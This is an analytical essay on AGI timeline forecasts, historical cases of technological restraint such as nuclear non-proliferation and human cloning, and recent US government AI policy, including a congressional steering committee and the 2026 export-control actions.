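One advantage of a model over a survey is that readers can see which assumptions produce the date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Epoch AI summarises the result as an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The last two figures are close to the 2026 panel's, although the definitions differ. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent, since the panel's experts have probably heard of Cotra's model.

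The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from how much AI already helps programmers. Its 2026 model predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a much narrower milestone than AGI. In the simplest version of the model, AI makes programmers *u* times as fast today, the excess *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of *U*. The waiting time in months is then

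*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central estimates are *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20, which give 21 months, or early 2028 if we count from mid-2026. The result depends heavily on *u*, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The wait is 13 months if *u* = 4 and 44 months if *u* = 1.04.

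The group also extrapolated from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue and got similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods themselves and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. One of them lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% to allow for unnoticed mistakes.

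The group now states that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The dates therefore don't account for regulation, treaties or sabotage, and cannot be evidence that AGI will arrive despite these obstacles.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. The combined forecast on the prediction website Metaculus also moved later in 2025, as did the forecasts of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Between January and April 2026, nearly every well-known forecaster who changed a published date seems to have made it earlier. Their definitions of AGI vary a good deal, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the dates.

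Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. They argue that this consistency strengthens the signal, but it does so only to the extent that the methods are independent, and they share many inputs. Survey respondents read about the compute-based models, modellers adjust their assumptions to fit the judgement of researchers they respect, and everyone sees the same METR charts. A striking new AI model can therefore move all the forecasts together, even though it is a single piece of evidence.

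### Anthropic's staff and the American public

People who build AI might know something that outside experts don't. For its study *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asked its staff and American adults largely the same questions in August 2026. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

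The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today, so they differ mainly over how fast it will improve. Anthropic's staff use the best models every day and see some of them before release, which is a good reason to take their view seriously. But people who expect little from AI are less likely to apply to work there, and staff benefit if investors expect a lot. The survey cannot separate inside knowledge from these other influences.

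The comparison also has smaller flaws. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel answered the public survey, and 1,334 employees answered the internal one. The public could answer "don't know", while employees could only skip a question. The analysis left out the 12% to 21% of the public who answered "don't know" on a given question. When the polling firm repeated the public survey in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. The increase may reflect news about AI or just a difference between the two samples.

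People who work in the industry do not always have such high expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry in its first three survey rounds. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. However, only about a quarter of the industry group worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparisons provide little evidence about what staff at a company like Anthropic expect.

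### The forecasters' record

Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecasts have been resolved yet, so there is no way to measure how accurate anyone's are. However, some of the same forecasters have also made predictions about narrower milestones, and several of those milestones were reached earlier than predicted.

In 2023, surveyed researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven that includes the Riemann hypothesis, and 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 4 percentage points a year. Alpöge and Claude's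 computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, about 24 years before the date that the 2023 survey implied.

An unlikely event doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, but forecasts of METR's time horizon show the same tendency. At the start of the spring 2026 survey, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

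The panel's longer forecast looks even more cautious. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Getting from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. Even at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, that would take 17 months, until the autumn of 2027. An expert who says 2030 must therefore expect progress to slow sharply or be allowing for some obstacle that the trend does not show.

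Other forecasters have expected AI to advance too soon. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. A year after that deadline, the best models still could not do Epoch AI's office work to its standard. The AI Futures Project has checked its own scenario, *AI 2027*, against events and estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario's biggest errors concerned human behavior rather than technology. For example, it predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and the group has seen no sign of that.

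Experts in surveys have thus tended to predict progress too late, at least on tasks that are easy to score, while some of the best-known enthusiasts have predicted it too early. The experts' past errors may not justify moving the panel's 2050 date much earlier, because the institute's definition requires success in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on whichever occupation AI masters last. Experts could badly underestimate progress in mathematics and programming and still be right about, say, diplomacy or managing a large company. The record is a good reason to give more weight to early dates than the median expert does, but we can't tell from it how much more.

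### Who answers, and what they are asked

Grace and colleagues received full or partial responses from only 15% of the researchers they contacted. They kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't especially attract people with strong opinions, offered payment, and found no sign of a large bias when they compared respondents with non-respondents. These precautions were sensible, but the two groups could still differ in opinion in ways unrelated to observable traits such as seniority or field.

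The wording of a question can distort survey results more than a low response rate. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to human survival. Those who first saw examples of the odds of other rare events gave answers nearly a million times lower than those who were only asked for a percentage. The effect should be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers and have thought more about AI, but the 69-year gap between their forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations" shows that it is not negligible.

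The Forecasting Research Institute made a different kind of mistake in its first report. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at that time. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone would choose "rapid", even though the first person rules out such dramatic progress.

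The institute corrected the report in November and December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI does not have this flaw, because it asks for the probability of one definite event, that more than half of the panel will agree.

A second complaint was that the survey had no option for less progress than the "slow" scenario, which already described a great deal, including AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs lasting eight hours and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. The institute replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match. That is reasonable, but a scale that starts so high may lead respondents to treat rapid change as normal. In mathematics, at least, AI soon did better than in the slow scenario, where it rarely found new solutions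 to difficult problems.

### How far apart informed people are

Wording the questions better would not remove most of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. On the question about the Millennium Prize Problems, a quarter of the experts gave a chance of at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

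A median does not show this disagreement. If half of a government's advisers expect AGI by 2032 and the other half expect it after 2070, a plan built around 2050 suits neither group. The government would do better to ask what preparations early and late arrival would each require, since they differ.

The surveys also lack conditional questions about how a forecast would change under different policies, which Sarma and colleagues recommend. The answers would help most in assessing the inevitability claim. A panel could estimate the chance of AGI by 2050 if the United States and China agree to a ban with inspections, and the chance if they make no agreement. If both figures were close to 100%, the experts would be endorsing the strong form of inevitability; if only the second were, the weak form. An overall figure of 40% is compatible with almost any view about what a ban would achieve, because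 it also depends on how likely each expert thinks a ban is.

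## Historical cases: whether what can be built gets built

The closest evidence on what a ban would achieve comes from other technologies that people could have built but chose not to. Some of the people closest to AI think restraint is hopeless. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, quotes William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who testified that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in AI development.

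Dally was describing algorithms that anyone can already download and no government could recall. Preventing a technology that does not exist yet may be much easier. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that innovation needs capital, educated people and the prospect of profit, while a country that copies an existing technology starts with the design and knows it works.

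### Why a feasible technology might get built anyway

A state that holds back alone may fall behind one that doesn't. In a comment on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025), an essay against inevitability, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that the American and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from building AI that might overthrow them. He adds that they would need to be far more convinced of the danger to do so while a foreign competitor carried on. He also thinks that an American pause without an agreement would shrink the country's lead and leave less room for safety work later. Another commenter replied that the follower might slow down too, since it copies the leader's models and smuggles its chips. Shulman partly agreed but still expected the gap to close. His argument supports only the weak form of inevitability, because it is about what happens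 without an agreement.

Profit gives companies a reason to build even where states are not in conflict. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) estimates that AI could raise economic output by several orders of magnitude, and concludes that regulation might delay this but probably not for several decades. It acknowledges that history offers little guidance, because few if any earlier technologies could have raised output even tenfold. Its conclusion therefore depends on the size of the potential economic gain rather than on a record of failed bans.

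Several teams often reach the same invention at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, so stopping Bell would not have stopped the telephone. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one four months later. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's release that such a model could be built, so this is partly a case of copying.

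Finally, a ban is of little use if nobody can check compliance. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 advanced chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that had trained a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, so inspectors would have to prevent the training.

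### Why frontier AI might be easier to stop than most technologies

AI is also most exposed during training. According to Barnett, a small number of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and a few suppliers provide the memory and lithography machines those factories need. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. So few people can advance the frontier of AI that a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

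*On Inevitability* (2026), a blog essay, makes the same case more bluntly. It says that two companies in one city lead the field and spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly, while the same researchers keep moving between employers. If a lone genius could build superintelligence on a laptop, nobody could stop it, but companies don't build AI that way. The essay's list of leading companies leaves out Google and every Chinese developer, though a fuller list would still be short.

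This concentration may not last. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a training run that needs *N*₀ chips today will need only *N*₁ chips after

log(*N*₀/*N*₁) / log(*g*)

years, assuming the same chips and the same training time. Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. A run that takes 100,000 chips now would then fit on 100 chips in 6.3 years at the slow rate and 1.7 years at the fast one. A ban that only limited the size of training runs would need a steadily lower limit, so Barnett's version also restricts research into better algorithms. Such research leaves far less physical trace than a data centre does.

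### States that gave up nuclear weapons

In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. Most experts at the time agreed that countries able to build such weapons would inevitably do so. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, by the grantmaker Carl Robichaud, recounts President John F. Kennedy's warning in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

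A month earlier, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. China and Israel did so by then, India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa acquired weapons a few years later. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, never did. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme. Sixteen or 17 of them launched one (two published summaries of the paper differ), and ten acquired weapons. 环球杂志's *全球核风险多点升温* (2026), citing the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counted nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026.

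Brookings's (2016) review of the early forecasts explains that analysts had looked at what states could build and neglected what they wanted. O'Neil concludes more broadly that states do not inevitably seek the most powerful weapons within their reach. What they wanted also depended on what others offered or threatened. Robichaud attributes states' restraint to security guarantees from the superpowers, export controls, sanctions backed by occasional military strikes, and a norm that strengthened over time. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, puts most weight on American influence.

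Some of the forecasts that nuclear weapons would spread may have helped prevent it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that officials who feared proliferation created the inspections and penalties that limited it. A confident forecast of AGI could likewise prove wrong if it frightened governments enough to restrict AI development.

Sweden worked towards a nuclear bomb from 1945 and by 1968 could have produced one within a few years. That year it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a non-nuclear state. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010) attributes the decision to public opposition, conflict with the civilian nuclear programme, American pressure and stronger international norms. *Sweden's Slippery Slope* (Lind, 2026) mainly credits public opinion and the Social Democrats' women's organisation. Lind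 directs an anti-nuclear campaign group, so she has reason to stress campaigning, and Jonter's mix of causes seems more likely. Sweden has never restarted the programme, though as a NATO member it now accepts the protection of its allies' nuclear weapons.

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled them, dates the strategy of deterrence to April 1978. The government completed six bombs. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and approved their elimination in principle that November. Workers began taking the first one apart in July 1990, and South Africa joined the NPT a year later. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993.

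Stumpf argues that the weapons had become a liability because the external threat had gone. He was an insider with a reputation to protect, and critics suspect that the white government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. On either account, the bombs had lost their value to their owners, and the treaty increased the benefits of giving them up.

Nuclear restraint among most states has lasted for more than half a century, but it is under strain. The Carnegie Endowment's newsletter *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) listed a survey in which most South Koreans wanted nuclear weapons. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the NPT's review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, as the previous two had over other regional disputes. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) describes a growing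 problem of states that stop just short of a weapon. A government could do something similar with AGI by buying the chips and training the staff while putting off the final step.

### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969. This was a small sacrifice, because President Richard Nixon's advisers saw little military use for the weapons in a country with a nuclear arsenal.

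The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The deception lasted until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

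AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this programme as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. Many of the Soviet scientists apparently assumed the Americans were cheating too. There was no inspection system, which might have exposed the Soviet work or reassured those scientists about the Americans, so each government had to guess. The violation brought the Soviet Union no visible strategic gain. If the advantage claim is true of AGI, a successful cheat would gain far more, so other states would demand much better verification before agreeing to stop.

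### Cloning, supersonic airliners and the argument from profit

Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Many people expected a human clone to follow within years. Dozens of countries have since banned human reproductive cloning, including Britain in 2001, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but nobody has shown that a cloned human exists.

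Moral objection was the main restraint on human cloning, but there was also little incentive to attempt it. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, a success rate that would be unacceptable in human pregnancies, and infertile couples have better options. A similar norm against editing the genes of embryos failed when a scientist saw more to gain. In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Most of his colleagues condemned the work, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

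States built supersonic airliners and then stopped. Kennedy backed an American design in 1963, partly to avoid losing the market to Britain and France, who were developing Concorde. Congress ended the funding in 1971 over cost, noise and environmental harm. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months in 1977 and 1978.

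Supersonic passenger flight ended mainly because of cost, and a 1973 American ban on supersonic civil flight over land shrank the market further. No supersonic airliner has carried passengers in the two decades since Concorde retired, but that may change. President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban in June 2025, and several companies are designing new aircraft. Rivalry led to two supersonic airliners being built and flown, but it didn't keep them flying at a loss. The United States dropped out of the race to build one and suffered no obvious harm.

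Cloning and supersonic travel had small markets, so they are weak tests of the argument from profit. AI Impacts has studied three technologies with much more at stake. One is geoengineering, deliberate intervention to cool the climate. The group estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Many countries have also limited nuclear power, at a cost of billions of dollars a year. During the COVID-19 pandemic, drug companies did not speed up vaccine trials by deliberately infecting volunteers, although this might have saved many thousands of lives.

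These cases weaken the idea that someone will always develop a technology worth a trillion dollars. But AI companies already charge for what they build, while no company could have charged the world for a cooler climate. AI Impacts regards this uncertainty about who would collect the gains as the biggest reason to doubt its own examples.

### Two races against a rival that was far behind

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working on atomic bombs. The fear was reasonable because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had taken over in Czechoslovakia. In the summer of 1942 Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the American project, warned that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they could drop atomic bombs in 1943,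 a year before American ones were due.

That same year, German officials decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and kept the research small. An Allied intelligence mission learned this from papers it captured in Strasbourg in November 1944. The last German experimental reactor, which the mission reached in April 1945, had never sustained a chain reaction. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, employed over 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion.

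American work continued after the discovery. Joseph Rotblat, one of the project's physicists, left when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project was well under way, and the United States still had a war with Japan to end. The Guardian quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who is not sure when, or even whether, anyone would have built an atomic bomb if the United States had not done so during the Second World War. His doubt about the timing is easier to accept than his doubt that anyone would have built one at all, given how many countries later tried. Soviet scientists, helped by spies and by knowing that a bomb would work, tested one in August 1949, earlier than American intelligence had thought possible. The American effort to beat Germany, which was barely pursuing a bomb, thus led to a real arms race with the Soviet Union.

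The missile gap began with the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States:

| Date | American estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100 possible during 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
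| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The true number in 1961 was about four. Even the corrected estimate was at least double that, and the forecast of 500 was more than 100 times too high. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 McNamara told reporters that there wasn't one, and photographs from the first American spy satellites soon confirmed this.

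The United States nonetheless went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The missile gap now heavily favoured the United States, which was one reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and the Soviet Union built so many more afterwards. This is a clear example of a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures look threatening to the other and leave both less secure.

In both races, analysts based their estimates on what the rival was able to do, as early forecasts of nuclear proliferation did. Analysts who judge a rival's AI programme by its scientists, chips and ambitions could overestimate it in the same way. They could also underestimate it, as US analysts underestimated the Soviet nuclear programme before its first test in 1949.

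### How far the cases carry over to AI

| Case | Visibility of the work | Commercial value | Could a small effort succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fuel plants are hard to hide, finished bombs easy | None for bombs, large for nuclear power | A small state's could, a private group's probably not |
| Biological weapons | Low, since it resembles vaccine research | None for weapons, large for the underlying biology | Yes, for crude weapons |
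| Human cloning | Low until a birth | Small | Probably, in a skilled clinic |
| Supersonic airliners | Complete | Too small to cover the cost | No |
| German bomb project | Low until troops captured the laboratories | None at the time | No |
| Soviet missiles | Low until satellites photographed the sites | None for missiles, some for space launch | No |
| Frontier AI | Data centres are visible, their workloads are not | Very large, and at every stage | Not at present |

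Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AI in physical terms, because both depend on scarce inputs and large facilities. Robichaud suggests that computing power could serve as a choke point for AI, as enriched uranium and plutonium do for bombs. Barnett adds that the Americans and Soviets accepted intrusive inspections under their arms reduction treaties despite deep distrust. But AI Impacts points out that inspectors know what bomb fuel looks like, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine.

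The comparison is much weaker on commercial value. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that most uses of AI are likely to be commercial or to involve military support rather than weapons, and that AI is harder to keep from others than nuclear technology. Swedish ministers could cancel their programme without taking a product away from anyone, but AI companies have something to sell at each stage of development. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas observes that states and firms have found it easier to drop technologies that needed a long development period with no profitable product along the way.

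Restraint may also have to work better for AI than it ever has. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine states counts as a success because the danger grows roughly with the number of weapons and owners. If one superintelligent system could endanger everyone, or give its owner a decisive advantage, a ban that held in every country but one would fail.

Maas's own list includes an AI programme. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year effort to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing. It did so out of disappointment with the results rather than fear. Two decades later, cheaper chips and more data made neural networks work well, and companies took up the goal again. A decision to abandon a technology because it performs poorly lasts only until it performs better.

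### How the choice of cases tilts the answer

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of people delaying, restraining or abandoning a technology, though many still need investigation. He argues that we underestimate restraint because the weapons that states decided not to build are much less well known than the ones they built. For example, few people have heard of the 10-gigaton nuclear bomb that Edward Teller proposed in the 1950s. Historians may also assume too readily that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

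A list made by looking for cases of restraint has the opposite bias. It will include projects that were bad ideas, such as nuclear-powered aircraft and France's hovertrains, and leave out the many valuable technologies that met little resistance. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separates the three cases the group has investigated from a longer list that it calls merely plausible. Without a count of all the feasible and valuable technologies of the past, neither side can work out how often restraint succeeds.

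Even with good data, the rate depends on what one counts. On Bleek's figures, only a third of the countries that explored nuclear weapons acquired them, but about 60% of those that launched a programme did. Companies and governments are already spending heavily on AI, so the higher figure may be the better guide. If one counts technologies instead of countries, the atomic bomb counts as a feasible technology that somebody built.

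That last way of counting matters most for the inevitability claim, which concerns whether *anyone* will build AGI. Non-proliferation is evidence only about stopping more states after the first. Of the four technologies this section has used to test restraint, human cloning is the only one that nobody is known to have achieved, and it also had the least to offer a government or a large company. The record therefore contradicts the general rule that states and firms build whatever they can, but it contains no clear case in which rival great powers both badly wanted a technology, could build it, and agreed never to do so.

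Timing also makes the historical cases harder to count. Weavers could have used the flying shuttle thousands of years before its introduction in 1733, and a human clone may yet appear. The claim that a technology will be built eventually is therefore almost impossible to refute, and *On Inevitability* proposes that anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable should have to say within how many years it will be built. If restraint delays a technology for 30 years, the claim that it will arrive within the ten years a government is planning for is false, even if somebody eventually builds it.

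## What the United States has said and planned

American officials who speak of an AI race with China mean several different things, and most of them are not AGI. Of the main federal documents since 2024, one calls for a race to AGI and another orders a study of AGI. The others concern American leadership in AI generally, faster military use of AI, and government access to new models.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

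The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, openly called for a race to AGI in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), submitted that November. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

The commissioners proposed two measures. Congress would authorize and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defense secretary would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in federal procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. Both measures would speed up work at private companies, and the recommendation does not mention a government laboratory.

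The two parts of the commission's definition of AGI are inconsistent. The commissioners wrote that AGI is as good as humans or better across all cognitive domains, and that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people in every domain would meet the first part but not the second, which describes superintelligence. Anyone who adopts this definition can skip the question of whether AGI would lead to superintelligence, although the advantage claim depends on it doing so.

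The recommendation gives no date for AGI and no evidence that China has a similar programme. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that were first to exploit rapid technological change had often shifted the global balance of power. Britain did so during the Industrial Revolution, but Germany and the United States caught up within a century, so the precedent supports the idea that moving first brings a large advantage but not that the advantage is permanent.

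### The committee that Congress ordered

Thirteen months later Congress enacted something much smaller. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces, told the defense secretary to set up a committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and the members include the second-ranking officer of each military service. Congress gave it these duties:

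- Write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".
- Analyse which technologies could lead to AGI, over several time horizons.
- Assess what adversaries may do with AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
- Work out how advanced AI would affect the department's networks and its commanders.
- Draw up a strategy for adopting such AI, with safeguards that keep human decision-making and let people override the system.
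- Develop defences against adversaries' use of advanced AI.

The section grew out of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025. Its wording changed in ways that bear directly on the five claims:

| | Rounds's bill | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
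| Definition of AGI | Able to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Adversaries | Their progress "towards the goal of achieving" AGI | Their use of AI, "including any pursuit or development" of AGI |
| Resources | Possible purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | An estimate of funding, staff and infrastructure |

The bill and the USCC both presumed that adversaries want AGI. In the law, Congress instead directed the committee to find out whether they do. The law gives no date for AGI's arrival and assumes only that AGI is likely enough to justify planning.

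Dropping the definition means the committee could study quite different systems depending on what its members take AGI to be. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's description to explain the term, under which AGI matches or exceeds people at *any* task, whereas Rounds had required only that it do so at most cognitive tasks.

It is unclear whether the committee exists. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met. The law doesn't require an announcement, so this is weak evidence that the committee doesn't exist. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

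The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and it shuts down at the end of that year. Even if it started on time, it might hold only three or four meetings before the report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will leave the work to subordinates who can satisfy the reporting requirement but can't settle hard disagreements. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report, which could contain an official American judgement on whether China is pursuing AGI, unless that judgement appears only in the classified annex.

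### Leadership in AI and speed in the military

*Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI but does not set AGI as a goal. Its measures are meant to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supply, and get other countries to use American technology. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

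An advantage of this kind comes in degrees. A country with the second-largest AI industry would still benefit from it, and the leader could later lose first place. The plan also compares AI's likely effects to an industrial revolution, which makes it a plan for transformative AI. An official who expected superintelligence in 2028 would want much the same power stations and data centres as one who expected only better software, so an outsider cannot infer from spending on them which official is in charge.

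Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 is about using AI, mostly AI that already exists. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, describes it as a call for a wartime footing and an "AI first" fighting force, with measures of how much AI helps a mission and new deadlines. Hegseth also wants models without usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications. By February the department had counted 378 uses of AI. The best known is Maven, which picks out objects in images and video so commanders can find them sooner.

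The most quoted lines in the strategy are about speed. Basumallik and colleagues cite "speed wins" and Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its operators intend. He may be right about a program that sorts drone footage, since a mistake does limited harm and an analyst can catch it. The argument gets much weaker for more capable systems, because they can do more harm if misaligned, and Hegseth does not say at what level of ability the balance would change. Someone who holds the extinction doctrine would say that for superintelligence, the risks of imperfect alignment outweigh the risks of not moving fast enough.

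Section 1513 of the same defence act, which became law three weeks before Hegseth's memo, directs the department to weigh the benefits of stricter security rules for its contractors against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues think the memo shows which of the two the department is likely to favour.

### A week in June

In June 2026 the US government acted both to speed AI up and to slow it down. In a memorandum on 5 June, the president told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their buying procedures within 120 days so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*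 (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, counts this as one of three brakes on AI since 2023, each stronger than the last. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

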